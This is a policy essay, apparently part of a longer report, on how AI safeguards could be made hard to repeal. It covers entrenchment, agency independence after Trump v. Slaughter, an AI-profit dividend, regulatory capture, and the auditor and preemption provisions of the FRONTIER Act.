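Some safeguards will require companies to give up something that is hard to replace with a profitable substitute. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell refrigerator makers something else. An AI company might similarly accept safety testing if it expected customers to prefer tested models or competitors to struggle with the cost. But a safeguard that gives the public a say in how the company is run takes away control, which the company can't make up for by selling another product.

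Reformers could also have less time to act in the case of AI. Of the five successful reforms, only the utility and ozone laws took less than 15 years, which is the earliest point of no return in Sahoo's (purely illustrative) simulation.

The closing-window argument depends most on whether reformers lose leverage while reform is delayed. Smokers died while Congress waited, but Americans in 2009 could still vote, sue and stop buying cigarettes. In 1975 shoppers could avoid aerosol sprays, and their choices hurt DuPont before any federal rule did. Most people in Britain had no vote in 1833, but they could petition Parliament, and the plantations could not run without enslaved workers. All of these industries needed workers and customers, and none was taking over the work that gave its critics leverage. If AI companies came to need far fewer people, the public could have less leverage after each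 failed attempt at reform.

People have regained lost leverage before, though slowly. Black citizens in the American South, whom landowners had shut out of politics after the Civil War, did not effectively regain the vote until a federal law passed in 1965, after decades of campaigning. Voters and members of Congress from outside the South, who had kept their own political power, helped them. If AI weakened nearly everyone's leverage at once, there might be few such allies.

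## Can a safeguard be made hard to repeal?

The Fifteenth Amendment, which banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, has never been repealed, but for most of the next century the federal government did little to enforce it in the South. A safeguard can remain law without protecting anyone, so one enacted early has to withstand neglect and evasion as well as repeal.

### Changing the rules or changing the politics

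Lawmakers can entrench a law by making the procedure for changing it harder. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call this formal entrenchment. They contrast it with functional entrenchment, in which lawmakers leave the procedure alone and change the politics around a policy, so that reversing it becomes expensive or unpopular. In an example they borrow, a legislature wants to keep bicycles out of a park. It cannot pass an unrepealable ban, but it can replace the concrete paths with gravel. A later legislature could still legalise cycling, but it would have to pay for new paths.

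Levinson and Sachs describe three ways to make a policy hard to repeal. Lawmakers can strengthen its supporters or weaken its opponents. They can change who belongs to the political community, for instance through immigration law. Or they can move the decision to a court, agency or international body that answers to different people. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature cut the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which usually campaign for Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. That made it harder for Democrats to regain the power to repeal the law.

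Opponents of safeguards can use the same methods. The sociologist Paul Starr applies the idea to wealth as well as law in *Entrenchment* (2019). For example, inheritance rules that passed whole estates to the eldest son kept the same European families powerful for centuries. If a government rebuilt its tax and welfare offices around one company's AI models, the cost of replacing those models would protect the company much as the gravel protects the bicycle ban.

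### How long American laws last

In 2010, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell published a study of how long federal programmes survive, covering all 2,059 set up between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress cut, altered or ended programmes more often after control switched from one party to the other. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that a programme in its first ten years had a 4–5% chance each year of changing or ending. At that rate, 33–40% would change or end within a decade.

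In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa reports that he and Nate Birkhead sorted bills introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types, and that formal repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. Sponsors of a new law can include something for everyone whose vote they need, but sponsors of a repeal can offer only a return to the old policy. Repeals are most likely in a law's first ten years, and when a united party has just won Congress after a long time out of power.

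Opponents can often weaken a law without repealing it. In 2017, after failing to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Republicans cut the penalty for going without health insurance to $0. Scheffler (2024) calls the Act's lost provisions its "ghosts". Some never took effect, such as a tax on expensive employer health plans, which Congress postponed twice and abolished in 2019. Something similar happened to Colorado's AI law. Scheffler partly blames "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", meaning that choices that help a law pass can make it easier to dismantle. For example, delaying a tax wins votes for it but also gives opponents years to remove it before anyone depends on the money.

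These figures cover only laws that passed, but the closing-window argument depends on how much difference passing them made. Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* compares more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. All the votes were within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, so the two groups should have been similar apart from the result. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the approved policies were in force, and so were just under 40% of the rejected ones, because many had passed at a later attempt. Winning the first vote therefore raised a policy's chance of being in force a century later by about 40 percentage points.

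This is the best evidence that early laws last, but it probably overstates how long a safeguard against AI companies would last. Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention after the vote. Policies that affected more people directly, or that attracted more news coverage, persisted less. A tax on the largest AI companies would affect a lot of people, and its opponents would not forget it. He also found that failed tax measures and failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, which would make an early victory less important.

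How a law passes also seems to affect how long it lasts. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, united ones. According to a later project report on Grantome, a website about research grants, Congress also amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government. Any federal AI law passed in the next two years will start with that disadvantage, although some amendments strengthen a law.

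Rushing a safeguard into law may also make it less likely to last. *The roots of legislative durability*, a University of Texas dissertation, analysed 268,935 provisions of federal law from 1789 to 2012. The most durable had usually gone through several committees and long deliberation, in a field where Congress already had experience. Few people in Congress have much experience of regulating AI. But provisions that get through several committees may last because they have few opponents, in which case spending longer on a controversial bill would not make it more durable.

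### Promises that nobody can enforce

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development of its models if their capabilities outpaced its safety measures. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and no outsider had to agree to the change. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

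A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, so it has the most reason to break a promise to pause when keeping it starts to cost money. A law covering every American developer would remove part of that problem, though foreign competitors would remain.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) says it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It could make a law easier to pass, because companies that already pay for auditors have less reason to fight a rule requiring them. It could also give Congress an excuse not to pass one.

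### Constitutions and treaties

A US constitutional amendment is the strongest formal protection available. It needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and approval by 38 states, so supporters who can't find 60 senators for a safeguard can't entrench it this way.

Legislators could not make a safeguard hard to repeal by writing a two-thirds requirement for repeal into an ordinary law. American courts have long held that a legislature cannot stop later ones from repealing its laws. The Senate's 60-vote rule protects existing laws, but a simple majority of senators can change the rule, and reconciliation bills bypass it.

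State constitutions are easier to change than the federal one. Woodward-Burns (2016) counts 146 state constitutions adopted since 1776, with an average life of 63 years and about 5,900 amendments in total. The federal constitution has had 17 amendments since 1791. In states such as California and Ohio, citizens can put an amendment on the ballot by collecting signatures, and the votes against data centres in November suggest that some safeguards would pass. But companies can collect signatures too, and federal law overrides state constitutions.

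A provision that is very hard to change may also put the whole document at risk. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated the life expectancy of a national constitution at about 19 years. Constitutions that were reasonably easy to amend tended to last longer, presumably because people could fix a problem without writing a new constitution.

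A treaty protects a safeguard by making any government that breaks it answer to other governments. But most modern treaties on weapons and the environment let members leave after giving notice. The United States gave six months' notice and left a nuclear missile treaty with Russia in 2019. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. Each time, the president decided without a vote in Congress, so leaving was much easier than repealing a law.

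Some treaties make leaving more expensive. Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. Italy left in 2016 and faced investor claims for years afterwards. An AI treaty could let members sell advanced chips only to one another. Most countries would then lose a lot by leaving, but the United States, where the leading chip designers are based, would lose less.

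### Agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has often tried to protect a policy by giving it to a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court largely ended that option on 29 June 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling the 1935 decision that had protected them. The Court treated issuing binding regulations, deciding cases and suing on behalf of the United States as executive powers, which the president must control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of other commissions at will too.

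The Federal Reserve may be an exception. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, keep her job. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as holding that the governors' protection is constitutional because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow and says it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. Texas Standard reports that the vote was 5–4 and that Cook stays only until the lower courts finish the case. A new AI agency would have no comparable history to rely on.

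The majority in Slaughter argued that officials who use the president's power should answer to him, and he to the voters. This argument has some force for anyone who cares about human influence, because people elect the president but not commissioners. But if Congress gave an agency strong powers over AI companies, each new president, including one close to the companies, could direct how the agency used those powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take them back.

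The ruling could affect the seven commissioners who would vote the public's shares under Sanders's bill. If voting shares counts as executive power, the president could dismiss them at will. A court might treat them differently from regulators because they would vote as owners rather than give orders to private companies. The Supreme Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and nobody has tested whether that power includes voting shares.

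Congress can still write rules about how a commission acts, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present or more than a bare majority to agree. Two days after the ruling, the FTC, which has five seats, voted 2–0 to seek comments on its statement about overriding state AI laws. A rule requiring four votes would have prevented that. It would also have let any president or Senate stop the agency from acting by leaving two seats empty, which would suit companies that oppose a safeguard.

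Protected funding has a similar record. In 2010 Congress arranged for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to draw its money from the Federal Reserve, so that opponents could not cut its funding in each year's budget. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In 2025 Congress passed a budget law that cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. The arrangement protected the bureau until a party that wanted to weaken it controlled both Congress and the White House.

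### Letting people sue

If a law lets people sue, they can enforce it even when the government won't. Since 2008, Illinois has let people sue companies that collect their face scans or fingerprints without consent, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the equivalent law. That office brought no case for more than a decade, then won $1.4 billion from Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2024. So public enforcement can be powerful, but it depends on who holds the office.

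Large payouts also give companies a reason to attack the law. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan could count as a separate violation. The legislature amended the law the next year so that a company owes damages only once per person. People could still sue, but for much less.

Federal courts require a concrete injury before they will hear a case. Someone whose annual dividend never arrives can show one easily. It would be much harder to prove harm from a government that had become a little less responsive to its citizens.

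### People who would notice if it ended

No special rule protects Social Security, the American state pension, from repeal. President Franklin Roosevelt designed it so that its recipients would defend it, and said that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Levinson and Sachs use it as their main example of functional entrenchment.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the old arrangements and give people a stake in the new ones. The 1978 deregulation of airlines lasted partly because the government closed the agency that had set fares, and airlines invested in routes and aircraft for the new market. A 1996 law meant to phase out farm subsidies left the farm lobby intact, and within two years Congress was sending farmers extra money.

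But beneficiaries can turn against a law, or fail to save it. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover catastrophic medical costs. It repealed the expansion the next year, according to Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement*. Older people had to pay for the new benefits themselves, and many better-off people, who paid the most, already had similar insurance.

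The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act subsidised clean energy projects, many of them in Republican districts. Eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal its tax credits "prematurely", and Ragusa thought the interests benefiting from the law gave it a good chance of surviving the next Congress. In July 2025 Congress kept parts of the law but ended many of the credits early.

Freitas-Groff's results also count against relying on beneficiaries, because he found no evidence that policies generate their own support over time. Social Security may be an exception. Its payments are large, regular and easy to notice, and recipients feel they have earned them. A payment from AI profits could also be large, regular and easy to notice, but people may not feel they earned it.

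### Many places at once

If many states pass the same safeguard, its opponents have to defeat it in many places, and members of Congress from those states have a reason to protect it. Since 2020, several Republican-led states have used federal money to expand Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2025 the Republican majority in Congress kept that expansion, though it added work requirements.

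A single act of Congress could still override every state's AI laws. But opposition from both parties helped defeat the 2025 attempts to do so, and that opposition gets stronger as more states pass laws, especially if both Republican-led and Democratic-led states do.

### Protecting an AI dividend

Alaska's dividend from oil money, which the state has paid to residents since 1982, is the closest test of a citizens' dividend from AI profits. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution put part of the state's oil income into a fund and allowed the government to spend only the fund's earnings. An ordinary law set the dividend, but politicians left the formula alone for more than 30 years. When the state asked voters in 1999 about using some of the earnings for public services, more than 80% said no.

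Then oil prices collapsed and the state ran short of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend, cutting it to $1,022 per person. The state supreme court upheld the veto, and the legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula since. The money in the fund itself, which the constitution protects, is still there.

Popular support delayed the cut for decades but did not prevent it. An AI dividend might also be cut just when people most needed it, because governments would lose income tax revenue if AI replaced many workers.

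The United States could go further than Alaska and give each citizen shares to own outright. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, so Congress can cut them. Shares, by contrast, are property, so the government would normally have to pay for them if it took them back. (The same principle would help the companies' present owners challenge a tax that took half their shares.) But citizens could sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to investors who ended up controlling the firms. A ban on selling the shares would prevent that.

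The table lists attacks on a national dividend, except for the last row, which concerns state dividends.

| Attack | What would help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Congress repeals it | The 60-vote rule, and payments that voters already receive | Senators abolish the rule |
| Congress cuts payments in a budget bill | Shares that citizens own and cannot sell | Congress taxes the income from them heavily |
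| The president dismisses the commissioners | Letting citizens vote their own shares | Few small shareholders bother to vote |
| A company underpays, and the government ignores it | A right to sue | Courts are slow, and legislators can limit damages |
| Companies move profits abroad | A tax treaty with other countries | Governments withdraw from the treaty |
| Companies win over the commissioners | Limits on the jobs commissioners can take afterwards | Companies find other ways to influence them |
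| Congress overrides state dividends | Dividends in many states led by both parties | Enough states give up theirs |

Making a safeguard hard to repeal helps least against companies that win over the commissioners, because those companies would counteract the public's formal power without changing the law. Even citizens who voted their own shares would need reliable information about what the companies were doing, and much of it would come from the companies.

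### Binding later majorities

Entrenchment takes decisions away from people who have not had a chance to vote on them. Levinson and Sachs set out the usual objections. Later legislatures know more than earlier ones, so they should be free to correct mistakes. A bad or extreme majority could use entrenchment to make its damage last. And if a majority cannot change the law, the government no longer reflects what people want. The objection that later legislatures know more is especially strong for AI, because a rule written in 2027 could cover a kind of system that nobody uses in 2037.

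Making a law harder to repeal may prevent fewer corrections than this suggests. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that genuine attempts to fix bad laws explain repeals, and party politics explained them much better. Most corrections probably come through amendments, so a law could make its main purpose hard to repeal and leave its details easy to amend.

Defenders of the closing-window argument can also reply that the objection assumes later majorities will still be able to get what they want. If AI has weakened most people's influence by 2040, a repeal that year may reflect what a few companies want. This reply is most convincing for safeguards that protect people's ability to decide, such as rules that keep humans in charge of elections and courts. It is weaker for a particular tax rate, which a later majority may have good reasons to change. But the dividend was the part of Alaska's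 arrangement that lawmakers had left to ordinary politics, and they cut it.

Lawmakers could instead include a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years so that one generation would not bind the next. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins and Ginsburg accept that some constitutions eventually need a comprehensive review, but they expect enduring constitutions to be better for democracy on the whole.

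A sunset clause is risky for a safeguard with powerful opponents because supporters must pass the law again to keep it. In the earlier illustration, where a bill must clear four stages, strong opponents could cut a bill's chance of passing to about 10% but could raise their own bill's chance to only 51%. A safeguard that needed renewal would therefore have about a 10% chance of surviving, compared with 49% for a permanent one facing a repeal attempt.

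The federal ban on assault weapons had a ten-year sunset clause and expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. The tax cuts of 2001 were also temporary, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2013, when letting them lapse would have raised taxes on most households. Supporters can win a renewal when many voters would immediately notice the loss, which is less likely for a rule about auditing AI models.

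A review clause avoids some of this risk. The law stays in force, but a committee or independent body has to report on it every few years and propose changes. A later Congress can ignore the report, though, and a law that nobody updates can become vulnerable in court. Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act's temporary provisions four times, most recently in 2006, when no senator voted against renewal. But in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed federal approval to change their voting rules, because it still relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s.

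## Would acting early hand the rules to the leading AI companies?

When a law is hard to repeal, its flaws are hard to remove too, including any that companies wrote into it on purpose. Companies may have the best chance to do that early, when few outsiders know which safety tests work or what they cost. Acting quickly could produce safeguards designed by the firms they are supposed to restrain.

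Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that since the printing press, new technologies have usually provoked wonder, then fear, then laws that protect established companies. He would rely instead on general law, such as liability for injuries and fraud, which courts can apply to any technology. That may be enough for someone whom a chatbot has defamed, but it does little for people who are losing their say over the economy, because nobody has injured or defrauded them in a way that a court would recognise.

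### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can give an industry things it cannot get by itself, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against newcomers. One of his examples was truck weight limits in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Protecting the roads would not require a limit that depended on the number of stations served.

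Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added in 1983 that such rules often have two groups of supporters, which he called bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists want a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers want it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public. Critics of AI regulation often cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. But a rule can still be justified when some of its supporters expect to profit from it. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and the limits still protected the ozone layer.

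*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter test for capture. A critic must give an account of the public interest that evidence could disprove, then prove that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the change and worked for it. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less useful but still better than no rule, from strong capture, which a critic can claim only by also showing that the public would be better off with no rule or a new one.

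People who want safeguards should repair a weakly captured law and oppose a strongly captured one. Yet critics often oppose a bill because a company supports it, though that support is only a small part of the proof needed to show strong capture.

### What studies of AI policy have found

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer what policymakers discuss. Thirteen described advocacy such as lobbying, ten described influence over academic research, and nine described control over information. Seven mentioned the companies' social status, and seven mentioned the media.

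The 17 experts interviewed worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. If they are right, waiting is a poor defence against capture, because companies may be using their influence to keep any law from passing. But the interviews can show only what these experts believe, not how often companies' methods of influence work.

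Some scholars fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. To test this, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the evidence each one cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the fear that companies capture regulators through information.

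That is mildly reassuring. But the study measured what people sent to regulators, not whether regulators acted on it. It left out 10,452 attachments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals. It also could not count private meetings, and a company that can call an official directly may not need to cite sources in writing. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

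### How a privacy law helped Google

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is the best-measured case of a technology law that favoured large firms. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside services, such as advertising and analytics, used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these services for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites and also found that Google lost less business than its rivals.

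*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It estimates that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that the overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising services. Websites also sent personal data to fewer companies, which was part of the GDPR's purpose. American technology companies had lobbied hard to weaken the law, so the rise does not look like capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. A law can help the biggest companies even if they don't want it, when small firms must meet requirements that only large ones can easily afford.

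Suppose that complying with an AI law costs every company $20 million a year. That is about 6% of the AI budget of a company spending $350 million a year, and less than 0.1% for one spending $30 billion.

### The FRONTIER Act

Size thresholds are the usual answer to this problem, and the leading federal AI bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), has three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The table is based on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Companies in each row also have the duties in the rows above.

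| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it does |
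| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Hire a licensed auditor to judge, at least every six months, whether its safety practices are good enough |

Most AI companies would have no duties under the bill, so it is unlikely to repeat the GDPR's effect on small firms. However, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that employs him, supports the bill but points out that its strictest duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory could spend well over $10 billion before selling anything and escape those duties. King also objects that the Commerce Department may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If a company learned to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing, the department could not extend the law to cover that model.

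The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write minimum standards for safety plans, licensing rules for auditors, and criteria for when a changed model counts as new. The companies' expertise would matter most in those six months. An earlier draft of the bill would have given $300 million over three years to the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill authorises no money for the new office except fees to cover a register of companies. An office without enough staff would probably have to copy much of its first rulebook from the companies' own practices.

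The main standard also leaves a lot of room for argument. An auditor must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The company that built the model will know the most about its benefits and risks.

### Auditors that companies choose

A very large developer would choose its own licensed auditor. King expects competition to reward good work, because no company wants an auditor known to be slow or incompetent. But a company may well want one known to be lenient. If five companies qualified as very large, an auditor that lost one would lose a fifth of its possible customers for this work.

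An experiment in India shows how much it can matter who chooses, pays and checks auditors. Gujarat required factories to have their pollution audited by private firms, which the factories chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories then polluted less.

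Repeating a pollution reading is much easier than checking whether a laboratory's safety practices are adequate, so AI auditors would have more room to be generous. The FRONTIER Act includes some protections:

- Auditors must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose where their money comes from.
- They send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes first.
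- The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check an auditor's findings.
- An auditor can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix.
- Congress's own watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, reports every year on whether auditors are independent.

Other provisions favour the auditors. Nobody could sue a licensed auditor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might agree to audit systems that could kill people, but this much leaves an auditor with little to fear apart from losing its licence, and a political appointee decides whether to revoke that.

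California legislators proposed two other approaches in 2025, but neither bill had become law by the end of the year. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could have used the certificate as a defence if sued by someone its model had injured. That would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification and an equally strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The FRONTIER Act protects the auditor from lawsuits but not the developer, so a company gains less from a favourable report. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

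### From a ceiling towards a floor

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. The draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the affected laws included a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

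Brad Carson, who co-founded the Public First network and runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn existing state rules from a floor into a ceiling (Roll Call). A letter against it was signed by 203 state legislators from 42 states (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations supported the draft, while the union federation AFL-CIO and the campaign groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised its preemption clause. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas congressman, also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

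The July bill is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill is aimed at. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. The ban would not cover a state dividend from AI profits or a limit on how state officials use AI.

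But the ban on state rules about incidents covers any AI model, while the federal duty to report them starts at 10²⁶ operations. A company just under the threshold would not have to report a dangerous failure to the federal government, and no state could pass a new law singling out AI developers that required the company to report it. The July bill also dropped the three-year limit, so its preemption has no end date. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised even a three-year freeze, telling a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

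The narrower scope still won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the June draft "net-negative as written". That is close to Carpenter and Moss's test for strong capture, though Bullock made no claim about what companies intended. According to King, he called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan reports that Public Knowledge now supports it too. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, has not gone that far, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

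In November, after the midterms, Trahan published an outline of a version that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would widen incident reporting and require companies to disclose their use of AI to build better AI and submit it to audits. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill would have to be reintroduced in January anyway.

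Someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective", and Fiefia's own Utah bill shows how hard that could be. The bill, which died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", would have given companies 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. But it would also have required a safety plan from frontier developers earning at least $500 million a year, regardless of their AI spending, so it would have covered some companies that the federal rule misses. A court could treat the bill as stronger than the federal rule, weaker, or stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

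A floor also gives companies less of what they want. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told the December panel that companies need one standard across the 50 states. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions. Alan Butler of EPIC proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would leave states less reason to go further. Companies might then get a strict standard that is close to uniform across the states.

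The bill may lose Republican votes it needs in the Senate if it doesn't put a ceiling on state laws, but it may lose Democrats and people like Roy if it does.

### Does company support prove anything?

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and third-party audits already had support from the large AI developers and safety advocates. Yandle's account gives people reason to be suspicious of that agreement, but the companies' support does not by itself show that they moved the policy away from the public interest. Companies may support a rule because they already follow it, expect a worse rule otherwise, or want competitors to behave responsibly.

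The history of the bill's text is better evidence. The sponsors narrowed the override of state laws between June and July. In November Trahan, without Obernolte's agreement, proposed replacing it with a federal floor that states could exceed, the opposite of what many large companies had asked for. The CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July. But the computing threshold that can only go up, the requirement to pass both size tests, and the auditors' immunity favour the industry. Showing that companies asked for those provisions would require drafts, emails or meeting records, and none seem to be public. The July bill might be weakly captured, but the evidence so far gives little reason to think it is strongly captured.

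### Later rules could be worse

Companies' advantage in knowledge may shrink as universities and government laboratories learn how to test AI systems. But their advantage in money is likely to grow, and so is the government's dependence on their products. Companies could capture later rules more easily or less easily, depending on whether their knowledge advantage shrinks faster than these other advantages grow.

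Railroad regulation suggests that agencies don't become harder to capture as they age. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became US attorney general the next year, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would side with the railroads more as it got older. His letter supports acting before an industry has learned to manage its regulators, but it also suggests that an agency created early has more years in which to be captured.

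A bad early law can protect the companies it regulates, as one did with tobacco. In 1964, soon after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, the Federal Trade Commission ordered cigarette companies to warn on packs and in advertisements that smoking could cause death from cancer. In 1965 Congress replaced the order with a milder warning that smoking "may be hazardous", required only on packs. The same law stopped states from requiring any other health warning on the pack. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, that a 1969 version of the law also blocked some lawsuits by smokers.

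Something similar happened with junk email. In December 2003 Congress passed a law that let companies send commercial email until the recipient objected. It overrode a California law, due to take effect two weeks later, that would have required permission first.

### Two ways to be wrong

Reformers who wait for a strong law may end up with none, but passing a weak law now may block a better one. Suppose the strong law is worth 100 and the weak one 30. If reformers wait, they get 100 with some probability and otherwise nothing. If they pass the weak law now, they get 30 and some chance of replacing it with the strong law later.

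Assume that a weak federal ceiling cuts the chance of a strong law later by four-fifths, because it satisfies companies and stops states from experimenting, while a weak floor cuts it by only a tenth. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

| Chance of a strong law later if reformers wait | Wait | Weak ceiling now | Weak floor now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 37 | 62 |
| 20% | 20 | 33 | 43 |

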